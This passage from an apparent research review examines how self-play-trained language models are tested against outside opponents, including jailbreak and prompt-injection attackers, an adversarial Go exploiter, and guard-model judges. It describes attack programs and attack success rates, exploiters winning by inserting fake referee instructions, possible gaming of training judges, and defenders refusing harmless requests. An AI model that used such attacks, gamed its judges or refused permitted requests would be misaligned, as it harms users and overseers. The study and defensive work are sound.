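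The four evaluation opponents also influenced the training design. Zhang and colleagues tried eight training opponents, from random play to strong tree search, and found that self-play gave the highest average win rate against those four. They also used final win rates to compare sampling temperatures and ways of valuing moves. The four opponents supplied no games for the self-play training, but they are not strictly held out, so the 54.8% against GPT-4 is probably somewhat inflated.

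Further rounds of training against the model's earlier versions raised the win rate at first, but it fell slightly in the third round. The authors attribute the drop to overfitting.

### When the training reward rises and outside wins fall

In *Breaking the Impasse*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared five self-play methods on three free-text games. In Don't Say It, each player tries to make the other say a secret word. In Negotiation, players trade resources that each values differently, and in Two Dollar, they split a sum of money under hidden constraints. The test opponents were three fixed models: GPT-5.1 and two small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite.

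With existing methods, the training reward in Negotiation rose and games grew longer, but the win rate against Gemini 2.0 fell. The increase in reward probably came from points for correct formatting, since the two players' rewards from the game itself sum to zero.

Wang and colleagues trace the failure to games that all end the same way. They measure the variety of outcomes by

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃) / log 3

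where the three probabilities are those of a win, a draw and a loss. H is 1 when all three are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. Training reinforces a game according to how far its reward differs from the average for that role. If every game ends in a draw, or the first player always wins, no game differs from the average and the model stops learning, however poor its play.

Their own method, DEPT, watches for low H combined with a stable average reward. When it finds both, it shifts the average used for comparison so that the common outcome earns less credit and rare outcomes earn more. These are the win rates for the 4-billion-parameter model, in percent, with draws counting as zero:

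| Method | Don't Say It: GPT-5.1 | Don't Say It: Gemini 2.5 | Don't Say It: Gemini 2.0 | Negotiation: GPT-5.1 | Negotiation: Gemini 2.5 | Negotiation: Gemini 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.3 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| SPAG | 37.1 | 26.8 | 14.6 | 9.0 | 23.0 | 18.4 |
| GRPO | 42.2 | 41.9 | 41.9 | 15.2 | 22.0 | 20.4 |
| MARS | 52.5 | 42.2 | 28.0 | 14.1 | 24.4 | 23.8 |
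| SPIRAL | 48.3 | 42.1 | 47.3 | 15.1 | 20.6 | 14.8 |
| DEPT | 56.6 | 55.0 | 58.6 | 17.8 | 36.5 | 43.7 |

Every method beats the starting model by a wide margin, but part of the gain comes from learning to follow the format, since the starting model had no instruction tuning. Changing the opponent can reverse the ranking of two methods. In Don't Say It, MARS does better than SPIRAL against GPT-5.1 but far worse against Gemini 2.0.

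DEPT has the highest score in every column. In Negotiation, it leads the best rival by 20 points against Gemini 2.0, the opponent that Wang and colleagues used to diagnose the problem, but by 12 against Gemini 2.5 and under 3 against GPT-5.1. Wang and colleagues also tested harder variants of the three games, and these variants were absent from training. On them, the 4-billion-parameter model led the best rival by 1 to 2.5 points, compared with 6 to 12 on the original games. With 768 games per figure, a lead that small could be due to chance. So DEPT improves play against outside opponents, but much of its advantage over other self-play methods seems tied to the games it trained on.

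Whether self-play helps may also depend on how much the opponent's strategy affects the game. *PillagerBench* (2025) had a language-model agent play a copy of itself in two Minecraft team contests, then tested it on built-in opponents. Its average points margin improved from −8 to −1.8 after 15 rounds in the first contest, but worsened from 3 to −5.2 after 20 rounds in the second. The authors explain that the opponent's strategy has little effect on a team's own objectives in the first contest, so learning to act efficiently helps against any opponent, whereas in the second the agent had specialised against itself. The test was small, with three repeats and one game per opponent at each checkpoint.

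### Cross-play between independent runs

Two players that train together can settle on private conventions, such as always opening with the same offer. Pairing players from separate runs reveals these conventions. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) turned this test into a measure called joint policy correlation in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*.

Testers repeat the same training several times, changing only the random seed. They then pair player 1 from each run with player 2 from every run, and record the average total reward of the two players. Suppose that three runs of a bargaining game produce this table, where the figures are invented and bold marks partners that trained together:

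| | Player 2 from run A | Player 2 from run B | Player 2 from run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 from run A | **9** | 5 | 6 |
| Player 1 from run B | 4 | **8** | 5 |
| Player 1 from run C | 7 | 3 | **10** |

Let D be the average on the diagonal and O the average everywhere else. The proportional loss is

R = (D − O) / D

Here D is 9 and O is 5, so R is 4/9. The players lose 44% of their reward when paired with players they did not train with, even though those players had the same training.

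Lanctot and colleagues measured this loss for small networks playing simple grid-world games. In laser tag it was 34% on the smallest map and 72% on the largest, where each player could see less of the action. In an apple-gathering game it was only 0.3%, presumably because the players didn't need to coordinate. Training each player against a mixture of earlier policies, instead of one partner, cut the laser-tag losses to between 6% and 15%.

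The measure doesn't suit most of the language games above. In a zero-sum game the two rewards add up to zero, so D is zero and R is undefined. Scoring a win as 1 and a loss as 0 doesn't help, since every game then totals 1 and R is always zero. Testers can instead track one role's win rate. If the defenders in Adversarial Taboo beat attackers from their own run more often than attackers from other runs, the defenders have probably specialised. But the attackers may also have specialised against those defenders, and the two effects can cancel out.

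The cross-play tables for language models match different methods or checkpoints against each other, rather than repeat runs of the same method. SCO-PAL's model won 77% of its games against the untrained model but only 52.7% against SPAG's model, which over about 600 games is consistent with an even match.

A small loss in cross-play is only limited evidence that a model will do well with agents from outside its training. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) found almost no loss from mixing simulated drivers from five runs. But such runs share their code and training method, so they can all learn a habit that agents trained elsewhere may not have. Language-model runs have even more in common if they all start from the same pretrained network.

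Mixing models from different developers is a harder test. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested mixed teams in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. Teams made up entirely of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points, and teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3. Mixed teams scored in between, whereas conventional game-playing networks tend to do much worse with unfamiliar partners. This evidence, which the paper calls preliminary, suggests that general-purpose language models already share enough conventions to cooperate. But these models had not trained together at Hanabi, so the results don't show whether self-play would preserve that ability.

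### Trained exploiters and the case of Solly

To train an exploiter, testers freeze the policy, put a new learner in the opposing seat and reward it only for winning. When the learner stops improving, they measure how much it wins in new games. They should repeat this for each seat and with several kinds of learner, because one exploiter's failure is only weak evidence that the policy is hard to exploit.

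*Beyond Reasoning* (Dewey, Botyánszki et al., 2025) gives an unusually clear example with Solly, an agent for Liar's Poker. In the main version, three players each hold three hidden digits from 1 to 3. They take turns making ever higher claims about how often a digit appears across all hands, such as "four 2s". When everyone else challenges a claim, the players count the digit. The player who made the claim collects one unit from each opponent if it was true and pays each of them one unit if it was false.

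Solly is a small network with two hidden layers of 256 units, not a language model. It takes a numerical description of the game as input and outputs a probability for each bid or challenge. It learned entirely by self-play.

The researchers froze Solly at several points in its training and, for each seat, trained an exploiter for a million steps against two copies of the frozen version. Exploiters won about 1.0 unit a round against Solly after 10,000 steps of self-play, but only about 0.25 against much later versions. A third copy of Solly would average zero across the seats, so further self-play had removed about three-quarters of what these exploiters could gain.

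The remaining 0.25 is a lower bound. Dewey and colleagues tried an exploiter with hidden layers four times as large, and it won no more, which suggests that network size wasn't the limit. A longer search or a different learning method might still produce one that wins more. Later versions of Solly may be both less exploitable and harder to learn to exploit within a million steps.

The two-player results show that a fixed panel can be much easier to beat than an opponent trained to exploit the model. Over 1,000 hands against each opponent, Solly won $19 per 100 hands from GPT-4.1 and $9 from OpenAI's o3, but lost $12 to its trained exploiter, all with standard errors of $3.

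The study also tested language models as players, with and without Solly's advice. Without it, all the models lost to Solly. When the prompt included Solly's move probabilities, most did better and some finished ahead. This comparison tests the effect of expert advice, so it provides no evidence about how self-play affects a language model.

Other exploiters have missed weaknesses that people found easily. *Reinforcement Learning* reports that fighting-game agents trained against varied opponents were harder for a trained exploiter to beat, but human players could still defeat them rather consistently by defending and timing low kicks.

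Tests against exploiters and tests against panels can also rank agents differently. In Leduc poker, Lanctot and colleagues found that agents trained with their own method won more from fixed opponents, but agents trained with a rival method were less exploitable. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) explain in *AlphaExploitem* that this happens because equilibrium play is safe against everyone but passes up profits from weak opponents. Their poker agent, which learned to spot weak play from earlier hands, won about twice as much from weak opponents in Leduc as an agent trained only in a league of its own past versions.

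### Penalising exploitability in SEPO

If exploitability is the worry, training could penalise it directly. Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, do this with a method called SEPO. It trains language models to maximise

u − λₑ·e − λ꜀·c − λₓ·x

where u is the model's average payoff, e is how much adversarial opponents gain from it compared with a fair result, c measures harmful collusion and x measures costs to others. The λs set the weight of each penalty.

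SEPO trains the model against scripted strategies, so it is not self-play. The exploiters that determine e are also fixed scripts rather than trained opponents, such as one that always defects in the prisoner's dilemma. The same pool supplies the training penalty and the test score, so the test isn't held out either. Arumugam and colleagues define a separate score against unfamiliar opponents but leave it out of their main results tables.

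In Kuhn poker, the exploiters' gain against Qwen 3.5-4B fell from 0.705 to zero after 75 training steps, then rose to 0.847 by the end of training. The reported best checkpoint is step 75. Against Gemma 4, the gain was already zero after the model had imitated expert play, before SEPO began.

The paper interprets a result of zero as convergence to the Nash equilibrium against this pool, but a pool of opponents can easily miss a weakness. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, always playing paper looks safe if no opponent in the pool plays scissors. Computing exploitability exactly would have been a much stronger test, and Kuhn poker is small enough to allow it.

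There is also some doubt about whether the penalty affected training at all. SEPO scores each sampled game relative to the average of its group. As the authors point out, subtracting the same penalty P from every game in the group changes nothing:

(uᵣ − P) − average of (u − P) = uᵣ − average of u

They say they avoid this by estimating the exploiters' gain separately for each sampled game. However, their printed algorithm subtracts the same P for every game, so the penalty would cancel. Some of the improvement may therefore come from ordinary training on payoff.

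### The Go precedent

Go provides the best evidence of what a trained exploiter can find in a policy that looks unbeatable. KataGo, a program that learned mostly through self-play, is far stronger than any human player. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly treats as safe until the adversary captures it.

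It won all 1,048 games against a KataGo network that moved without searching ahead, and 973 of 1,000 when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move. Ordinary search therefore did little to help KataGo.

KataGo's developers then added training on such positions. Against an updated network from May 2023, the original adversary won 118 of 2,000 games without search and none of 400 with search. When the researchers trained the adversary further against the new network, it began to win again. It still used a ring of stones, but in the middle of one side instead of the corner. A tester who used only the original adversary would have concluded that the problem was nearly solved.

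*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested more thorough defences: training on hand-built positions, repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different network architecture. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three.

### From board games to free text

The Go results support the rule that testers need to train a new exploiter after every fix, and this applies equally to language models. A win against an earlier attack shows only that the model has learned to handle that attack. Similarly, when a fixed panel of opponents influences several rounds of design, as SCO-PAL's did, a win against the panel shows only that the model has learned to handle those opponents.

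An exploiter's win would be less clear in meaning in free text than in Go, where KataGo lost under strict rules. An exploiter in a language game might win by confusing its opponent into an invalid move, or by inserting text that looks like an instruction from the referee. Testers have to decide in advance whether such wins count. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether their models learned to win by cheating or bluffing.

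In bargaining games, an exploiter can earn more by finding a deal that is better for both sides, so its higher score alone doesn't show that it exploited the frozen model. Testers therefore also need to record what the frozen model loses.

Compute is probably the main practical obstacle to training a language-model exploiter. Solly's exploiters were tiny networks, each trained for a million steps, while Wang and colleagues' self-play runs used models of 4 or 8 billion parameters and 51,200 sampled turns of play per task. But a language-model exploiter could start as a copy of the frozen model, which has already learned the rules, and train against the original for about as long as the self-play run.

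## Safety self-play tested with attackers it did not train against

In safety training, the outside opponent is an attacker, and tests can be fixed or adaptive. A fixed test sends every model the same stored list of harmful requests, many of them disguised. In an adaptive test, an attack program queries the model, reads the reply and tries again, so each model faces attacks made for it. Adaptive tests resemble tests with trained exploiters, except that most attack programs search for a working prompt instead of training a new attacker.

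The studies below use many of the same tests. HarmBench, WildGuardTest, WildJailbreak and DAN are fixed collections of harmful requests. PAIR, TAP, AutoDAN, GCG and X-Teaming are published attack programs. All of these programs produce readable text except GCG, which produces strings that no person would write. X-Teaming attacks over several turns of conversation, and the others send a single message.

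### Self-RedTeam against fixed and adaptive tests

Liu and colleagues trained five models with Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender. They also included examples of helpful answers to harmless questions in the training to keep the models good at ordinary conversation. On the fixed tests, all three Qwen models improved on every measure of resistance to harmful requests. For Qwen2.5-14B, the attack success rate fell from 74.2% to 37.2% on WildJailbreak's disguised requests, from 21.7% to 10.6% on DAN, and from 13.1% to 6.4% on HarmBench's precomputed attacks.

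They then ran three attack programs that had no part in training. These are the attack success rates before and after self-play, in percent:

| Model | PAIR | AutoDAN | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 29.7 → 14.8 | 51.8 → 45.2 | 88 → 62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.5 → 18.5 | 55.5 → 33.6 | 88 → 80 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 21.8 → 10.8 | 17.0 → 10.5 | 76 → 66 |

Every attack success rate fell, so some of the gain carries over to outside attackers, but how much depends on the attacker. For the 14-billion-parameter model, self-play halved PAIR's success rate but cut X-Teaming's only from 76% to 66%. X-Teaming achieved 33 of the 50 harmful goals tested, down from 38. The standard error of that difference is about 9 percentage points, so it could easily be chance. Of the three X-Teaming drops, only the smallest model's, from 44 goals to 31, is clearly larger than chance would produce.

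The design of the training game may explain the pattern. Each game consists of one message and one reply, and its attacker, like PAIR, is a language model that rewrites a harmful request. X-Teaming attacks over three turns, a format the defender never trained on. It also makes ten attempts at each goal, but this explains little of the difference. If a single success is enough and the attempts are independent, 76% and 66% correspond to about 13% and 10% per attempt, a reduction of only about a quarter.

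### What a learning attacker adds

Liu and colleagues tested the argument for self-play, that an attacker that keeps learning teaches the defender more than a fixed set of prompts can. They trained a second defender on fixed prompts with the same judge. During training, this defender soon gave almost no harmful answers and refused harmful requests more reliably than the self-play defender. On outside tests, the self-play defender often did better. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on two of these tests and the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that each defender answered.

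| Model | WildJailbreak: fixed prompts | WildJailbreak: self-play | DAN: fixed prompts | DAN: self-play | Harmless answered: fixed prompts | Harmless answered: self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.5 | 53.9 | 32.8 | 33.0 | 98.5 | 96.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.6 | 48.9 | 21.4 | 22.2 | 99.2 | 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.5 | 37.2 | 10.4 | 10.6 | 98.8 | 96.9 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 25.9 | 21.4 | 23.0 | 23.9 | 94.1 | 93.6 |
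| Llama 3.1-8B, safety removed | 43.2 | 24.0 | 45.2 | 39.6 | 89.4 | 80.6 |

Self-play did better on WildJailbreak for all five models, but on DAN only for the last one. On the standard Llama model, the fixed-prompt defender did better on six of nine measures of resistance to harmful requests and tied on one. WildJailbreak is also a less independent test than DAN, because Self-RedTeam's training requests came from it.

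Without the added conversation examples, self-play has a larger advantage. DAN attacks succeed 4.0% of the time against the 14-billion-parameter self-play defender and 12.2% against the fixed-prompt one. But both versions are much worse than the original model at following ordinary instructions. On AlpacaEval, where a judge compares answers with GPT-4o's, the original model won 37% of comparisons and these two won 21% and 23%. Liu and colleagues ran the adaptive tests only on the original and self-play models, so those tests can't show whether self-play is better than fixed-prompt training.

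The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the attacker improving. The fixed-prompt defender seems to have trained only on plain requests, while the self-play defender also trained on rewritten ones, which gave it 50% more training samples. The rewritten requests might have helped even if the attacker writing them had never improved.

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, separated the two effects. Their method, AdvGame, trains the attacker and defender as separate models, with a judge that compares two answers instead of scoring each one alone. In one version, the attacker learned to write in the right format but did not get better at attacking. For Qwen2.5-7B, the attack success rates were:

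| Test | Before training | Attacker that doesn't improve | Attacker that learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 31.6 | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| WildJailbreak | 69.6 | 16.6 | 8.5 |
| DAN | 36.3 | 15.0 | 10.3 |

Training against the attacker that doesn't improve produces 82% to 99% of the full gain. Letting the attacker learn produces the rest, which matters most on WildJailbreak, where it halves the remaining attack success.

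*CHASE* (2026) reports stronger evidence in favour of a learning attacker. After training on prompts that such an attacker had discovered, a defender scored 43.2% lower on a measure of harmful compliance, averaged over five unfamiliar kinds of attack. An otherwise identical defender that trained on one fixed family of attacks did not generalise to them. The CHASE and AdvGame results are compatible if the variety of attacks is what matters, because AdvGame's attacker writes new prompts even when it isn't improving, whereas a single family of attacks offers much less variety.

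### Three arguments about the judge

WildGuard supplied Self-RedTeam's training reward and also scores many of the fixed tests, so the model might have learned to get good WildGuard scores instead of becoming safer. Liu and colleagues give three arguments against this possibility.

First, they retrained Qwen2.5-7B with another classifier, Qwen3Guard, as the training judge and kept WildGuard for testing. The new model did better than the WildGuard-trained one on 8 of 11 measures. If the original had learned to exploit WildGuard, it should have had an advantage whenever WildGuard did the scoring, so this result is good but not conclusive evidence that it had not. Qwen3Guard is newer and more capable, so the retrained model may have improved by more than the original gained from exploiting WildGuard. The two classifiers may also overlook some of the same harmful answers.

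The second argument is the strongest. Attack success fell in all nine comparisons, even though both the attacker and the judge came from outside the training. A classifier built for HarmBench scored the PAIR and AutoDAN attacks, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored X-Teaming. But the gain against X-Teaming is the least certain of the three, so the best-controlled evidence supports a smaller claim than the fixed tests do.

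The third argument is that four benchmarks, including DAN, come with predefined labels and so don't depend on a guard model. But the labels only record whether a request is harmful, so the model's answers still have to be judged. The appendix on evaluation describes sending them to a harmfulness or refusal classifier. Liu and colleagues also write that Self-RedTeam improves on all four benchmarks, but in their results Llama's score on StrongREJECT, one of the four, fell from 97.1% to 95.8%.

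Paulus and colleagues checked this more directly by having GPT-4o judge whether answers from Liu and colleagues' released Qwen2.5-7B model were harmful, not merely whether they were refusals. Attack success still fell on WildJailbreak, from 69.6% to 41.1%, and on HarmBench, from 31.6% to 16.8%. On DAN it stayed at 36.3%, although Liu and colleagues had reported a fall from 39.0% to 22.2%. Against PAIR it fell by less, from 45.0% to 37.2%. Paulus and colleagues were presenting a rival method, and their test settings may have differed in other ways. Still, most of the improvement holds under a different judge, except possibly on DAN.

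### AdvGame against outside attackers

Paulus and colleagues ran three attack programs directly against each finished model, so every defender faced attacks adapted to it. They also used AdvGame's own attacker, which counted as successful if at least one of its ten prompts worked. The attack success rates, in percent, were:

| Attacker | Qwen: original | Qwen: Self-RedTeam | Qwen: AdvGame | Llama: original | Llama: Self-RedTeam | Llama: AdvGame |
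|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45.0 | 37.2 | 7.2 | 42.5 | 23.7 | 9.1 |
| TAP | 48.8 | 40.3 | 10.0 | 49.0 | 34.5 | 12.8 |
| GCG | 61.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 | 42.8 | 25.3 | 24.4 |
| AdvGame's attacker | 55.6 | 40.9 | 11.3 | 34.4 | 15.9 | 9.7 |

The AdvGame defenders resist PAIR and TAP, which produce readable attacks, about as well as they resist the attacker they trained with, so there is little sign that their gains against readable attacks are limited to that attacker. GCG, which produces unreadable attacks, still succeeds against them about a quarter of the time, at least as often as it does against Self-RedTeam on Qwen. Paulus and colleagues say they deliberately excluded unreadable attacks from their aims, but a real attacker could still use them.

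On the fixed tests, AdvGame cut attack success against Llama from 29.7% to 2.1% on WildGuardTest, but only from 49.3% to 42.0% on DAN. Some of the WildJailbreak results are not strictly held out, because Paulus and colleagues used a sample of that collection's disguised requests for validation.

Their experiments also include a misleading training curve. When they replaced the judge that compares two answers with one that scores each answer alone, the validation rewards looked better for both attacker and defender. On outside tests, however, attack success rose from 8.5% to 30.8% on WildJailbreak and from 4.7% to 14.1% on HarmBench. The two reward curves came from different judges, so their heights were not comparable. Paulus and colleagues suspect that the single-answer judge was easier to exploit.

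### GPT-Red in controlled experiments

OpenAI has used self-play on a much larger scale, mainly to defend against prompt injection, in which text from a low-authority source, such as a web page or an email, is meant to make a model act against the wishes of its user or developer. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker trained against a varied group of defenders that were learning at the same time. The attacker earned rewards for valid, successful attacks, and the defenders earned them for resisting attacks and finishing their original tasks. The training used about as much compute as the reinforcement-learning stage of OpenAI's recent production models.

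In smaller experiments, the researchers compared three ways of supplying attacks to a defender. One used a frozen language model told to attack, another gave the frozen model a tool to test attacks on the defender, and the third used an attacker that learned through self-play. Self-play produced the fastest improvement and the highest final resistance on held-out tests of direct prompt injection, in which the attack arrives as an ordinary message in the conversation.

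Those tests were not fully independent of the method. Five of the six contain attacks from OpenAI's automated attackers, most of which were trained. Only Tensor Trust, a collection from an online game, contains attacks that people wrote. A defender that trained against a similar attacker may therefore get a higher average score.

Wallace and colleagues also paired attackers and defenders from different stages of one run. Later attackers did better than earlier ones against almost every defender, so the defenders' progress didn't come from the attacker getting weaker.

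*AgentSafeEvo* (2026) reports results for the same kind of test on tasks from 100 held-out seeds. The starting attacker beat the starting defender 55.8% of the time. The final attacker beat the starting defender 92.6% of the time but the final defender only 49.8% of the time, so both sides had improved a great deal. Comparing only the starting pair with the final pair would miss this improvement. The seeds were held out, but the attackers came from the same training run as the defenders.

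Wallace and colleagues also trained attackers against a fixed defender. They report, without giving figures, that these attackers did well mainly against that defender and worse against held-out ones. The attackers' gain was therefore partner-relative. Such an attacker is still useful for finding weaknesses in the model it trained against, but it is a poor general test of other models.

### How independent were the tests of GPT-5.6?

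OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, a production model. These are the main tests of its resistance to indirect prompt injection, where the attack arrives in material the model reads while working. The least independent test comes first.

| Test | New to GPT-5.6 | Shared with training | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The more successful half of GPT-Red's attacks | The particular attacks | The attacker and the kinds of task | Over 50% |
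| Withheld datasets, plus the whole domain of agentic coding | The tasks | The kind of attacker | Over 50% |
| A new exercise with GPT-Red attacking | The scenarios, and attacks adapted to GPT-5.6 | The attacker | Over 96% |
| Human attacks from a 2025 competition | The attackers, scenarios and attacks | None of these | 100%, after one grading correction |

The best result in the first two rows was 89%. In the first test, OpenAI sorted GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. Both halves came from the same source. The second test also changed the tasks to agentic coding, where a model edits files and runs software tools. GPT-5.6's training against these attacks included no agentic coding.

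GPT-5.6 does better as the tests become more independent, the opposite of what partner-relative gain would predict. But the tests also differ in difficulty. The first uses attacks chosen because they had succeeded, while the human attacks are older and their writers could not adapt them to GPT-5.6. Adaptive attackers have defeated defences that passed fixed tests, as Wallace and colleagues note, citing *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). The perfect score on the human attacks therefore shows that GPT-5.6 resists those attacks, but not how well the same people would do against it today.

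The new exercise is adaptive and uses a strong attacker, GPT-Red. On scenarios from the same competition, with GPT-5.1 as the defender, GPT-Red succeeded more often than the human competitors had. An attack success rate below 4% against GPT-5.6 is therefore a substantial result. This rate is an average over attempts, so a persistent attacker is more likely to succeed at least once. How much more likely depends on whether the successes are spread across many goals or concentrated on a few. Attacks on OpenAI's deployed systems should be harder, because those systems have extra protections that the exercise left out.

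The main limitation of the exercise is that GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from GPT-Red, the same attacker used to test it. GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. It could query GPT-5.6 and revise an attack, but it had not been trained to beat that model. The exercise shows that GPT-5.6 can resist GPT-Red's methods in unfamiliar scenarios, but it is much weaker evidence that GPT-5.6 can resist methods GPT-Red never discovered. As with KataGo, a stricter test would be to freeze GPT-5.6 and continue training GPT-Red against it.

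Testing with a different attacker would also help. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) reports results separately for the attacker that trained alongside the defender, two published methods that had contributed techniques to the training, and a third method that had contributed none. OpenAI itself ran all of the GPT-5.6 tests in the paper, although it used an outside competition and Tensor Trust as sources. A test by an outside team with its own attacker would be a more independent check of the whole result.

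It is also hard to tell how much of GPT-5.6's resistance comes from GPT-Red. In the new exercise, attack success fell steadily from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6, but all of these models had trained on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red. For direct prompt injection, Wallace and colleagues compare GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.1, which had no such training. On one class of attack, resistance was 5.2% for GPT-5.1 and 95.9% for GPT-5.6. That gap is too large to be noise, but the two models differ in much more than this training. The smaller experiments with frozen attackers are better evidence of the effect of self-play.

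### When the attacker runs out of variety

A defender can learn only from the attacks it meets, so an attacker that keeps repeating itself is a problem even if it usually wins. Liu and colleagues measured this by having GPT-4o assign about 250 attacks from each attacker to a published list of 35 tactics. If pᵢ is the share of attacks that use tactic i, the effective number of tactics is

2^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

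The effective number of tactics would be 4 for an attacker that used four tactics equally often. An attacker trained alone against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, and its effective number was 1.9. With self-play, the most common tactic accounted for 29.8% of attacks, and the effective number was 4.6. Liu and colleagues attribute the greater variety to the changing defender, which makes any one tactic work less well over time.

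Attackers can settle on a narrow set of approaches even when the defender keeps changing. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, trained attackers and defenders in alternation with GRPO, the group-based method described earlier, and its attackers tended to narrow in this way. The researchers tried two existing techniques for preserving variety. One helped slightly but was hard to tune. The other kept word choice varied but left the dominant strategy unchanged. They suggest rewarding new strategies directly.

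The attackers were effective despite their lack of variety. The best multi-turn attacker, which trained against GPT-4.1, succeeded between 82% and 93% of the time against three models not used in its training. Different models evidently share weaknesses, so a narrow attacker can score well on transfer tests and still leave large gaps in what its defender learns.

The defenders' results fit that explanation. These are the attack success rates for Qwen2.5-7B, before training and after training with attackers of two sizes:

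| Test | Before | With 7B attacker | With 14B attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 18.8 | 8.1 | 4.7 |
| WildGuardTest | 23.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| WildJailbreak | 85.9 | 31.7 | 21.2 |
| DAN | 39.3 | 25.7 | 24.0 |

Attacks from WildGuardTest almost stop working, but about a quarter of those from DAN still succeed. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the narrow range of attacks used in training may be the reason. They did not test this by varying the attacker's diversity while keeping its strength constant, and all of their defender tests use fixed prompts. WildJailbreak is a fairer test here than it was for Self-RedTeam, because the harmful requests used in training came from a different collection.

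The paper also compares these defenders with Self-RedTeam and AdvGame, but it copies those two methods' figures from Paulus and colleagues, who used a different judge. With the different judges, the untrained model's attack success rate on WildJailbreak is 85.9% in the Microsoft study and 69.6% in the AdvGame study, and on WildGuardTest it is 23.7% and 38.6%. Because these rates differ by around 15 points before any training, a ranking of the trained models is unreliable.

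Results also vary a lot between repeated runs. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained each version of their method with three random seeds. Without earlier training for the attacker, the average attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 32.1%, with a standard deviation of 16.9 points. The full method, which includes that training, averaged 21.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The averages favour training the attacker first, which fits the idea that a weak attacker gives the defender little to learn from, but three runs can't establish the size of the benefit.

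OpenAI saw the same narrowing in early runs with a single defender, so it added more defenders with different strengths. Wallace and colleagues then tested attacks made for one of nine frozen defenders on the other eight. Many did not transfer, which suggests the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

Sharing one network between the attacker and defender causes another problem, because the model may refuse to attack. In Self-RedTeam, Llama's attacker refused to write the attack about 25% of the time at the checkpoints Liu and colleagues sampled, compared with under 0.2% for the Qwen models. Llama's existing safety training had apparently carried over into the attacking role, which makes it easier for the defender to win.

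### Refusing harmless requests

Among the Llama defenders that Liu and colleagues compared on WildJailbreak, the one with the lowest attack success rate also refused many harmless requests. It was trained with a version of self-play that left out the private reasoning each player normally does before it writes. Attacks succeeded against it only 2.4% of the time, but it answered only 52.8% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, down from 98.4% before training. The defender trained with the full method answered 93.6% of these requests, but attacks against it succeeded 21.4% of the time.

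A simple way to combine the two numbers is to subtract the attack success rate from the share of harmless requests answered. A model that refuses everything scores zero, and so does one that answers everything. On WildJailbreak, the results for AdvGame and the Microsoft study are:

| Model | Harmful requests that succeed | Harmless requests answered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before AdvGame | 69.6 | 100.0 | 30.4 |
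| Qwen after AdvGame | 8.5 | 94.4 | 85.9 |
| Llama before AdvGame | 58.6 | 98.8 | 40.2 |
| Llama after AdvGame | 6.4 | 69.9 | 63.5 |
| Qwen before Microsoft's training | 85.9 | 99.2 | 13.3 |
| Qwen after training with 7B attacker | 31.7 | 95.6 | 63.9 |
| Qwen after training with 14B attacker | 21.2 | 88.8 | 67.6 |

All the trained models became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. AdvGame reduced the share of harmless requests that Llama answers from 98.8% to 69.9%. If it had done this by making Llama refuse more requests at random, attack success would have fallen to about 41%, not 6.4%. But Llama now refuses three in ten harmless requests of this kind, a large loss, although Paulus and colleagues describe the overall loss of compliance as slight. In the Microsoft study, the larger attacker lowered attack success by another 10.5 points and the share of harmless requests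 answered by 6.8 points. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often users send such harmless requests and how dangerous the successful attacks are.

A single test of over-refusal can miss the problem. On XSTest, another collection of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the AdvGame version of Llama improved from 84.4% to 88.0%, so a tester using only XSTest would have missed the loss on WildJailbreak. Testing only on WildJailbreak can also miss over-refusal. Liu and colleagues tested the same Llama model with LLM-LAT, a defence that doesn't use self-play, and it answered 82.4% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests but only 0.4% of XSTest's.

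Wallace and colleagues write that their evaluations of GPT-5.6 measure over-refusal, but they give no figure for it. An agent under attack can also be overcautious by ignoring legitimate instructions in the documents it reads or by abandoning the user's task. GPT-Red's training rewards defenders for completing that task, which should discourage both. Reporting a completion rate on ordinary tasks next to each resistance rate would show whether it did.

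## Self-generated tasks and games tested on outside problems

Besides attack prompts, a model can write its own maths problems, broken programs or exam questions to practise on. Testers then need only problems from another source, not an opponent. They can use these outside problems to check whether the solver has improved only at the kind of problem its own task-setter writes. But the solver's score on outside problems may also rise for reasons that have little to do with the practice, such as tidier formatting, and testers can detect that only with control experiments.

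### Rewarding problems of middling difficulty

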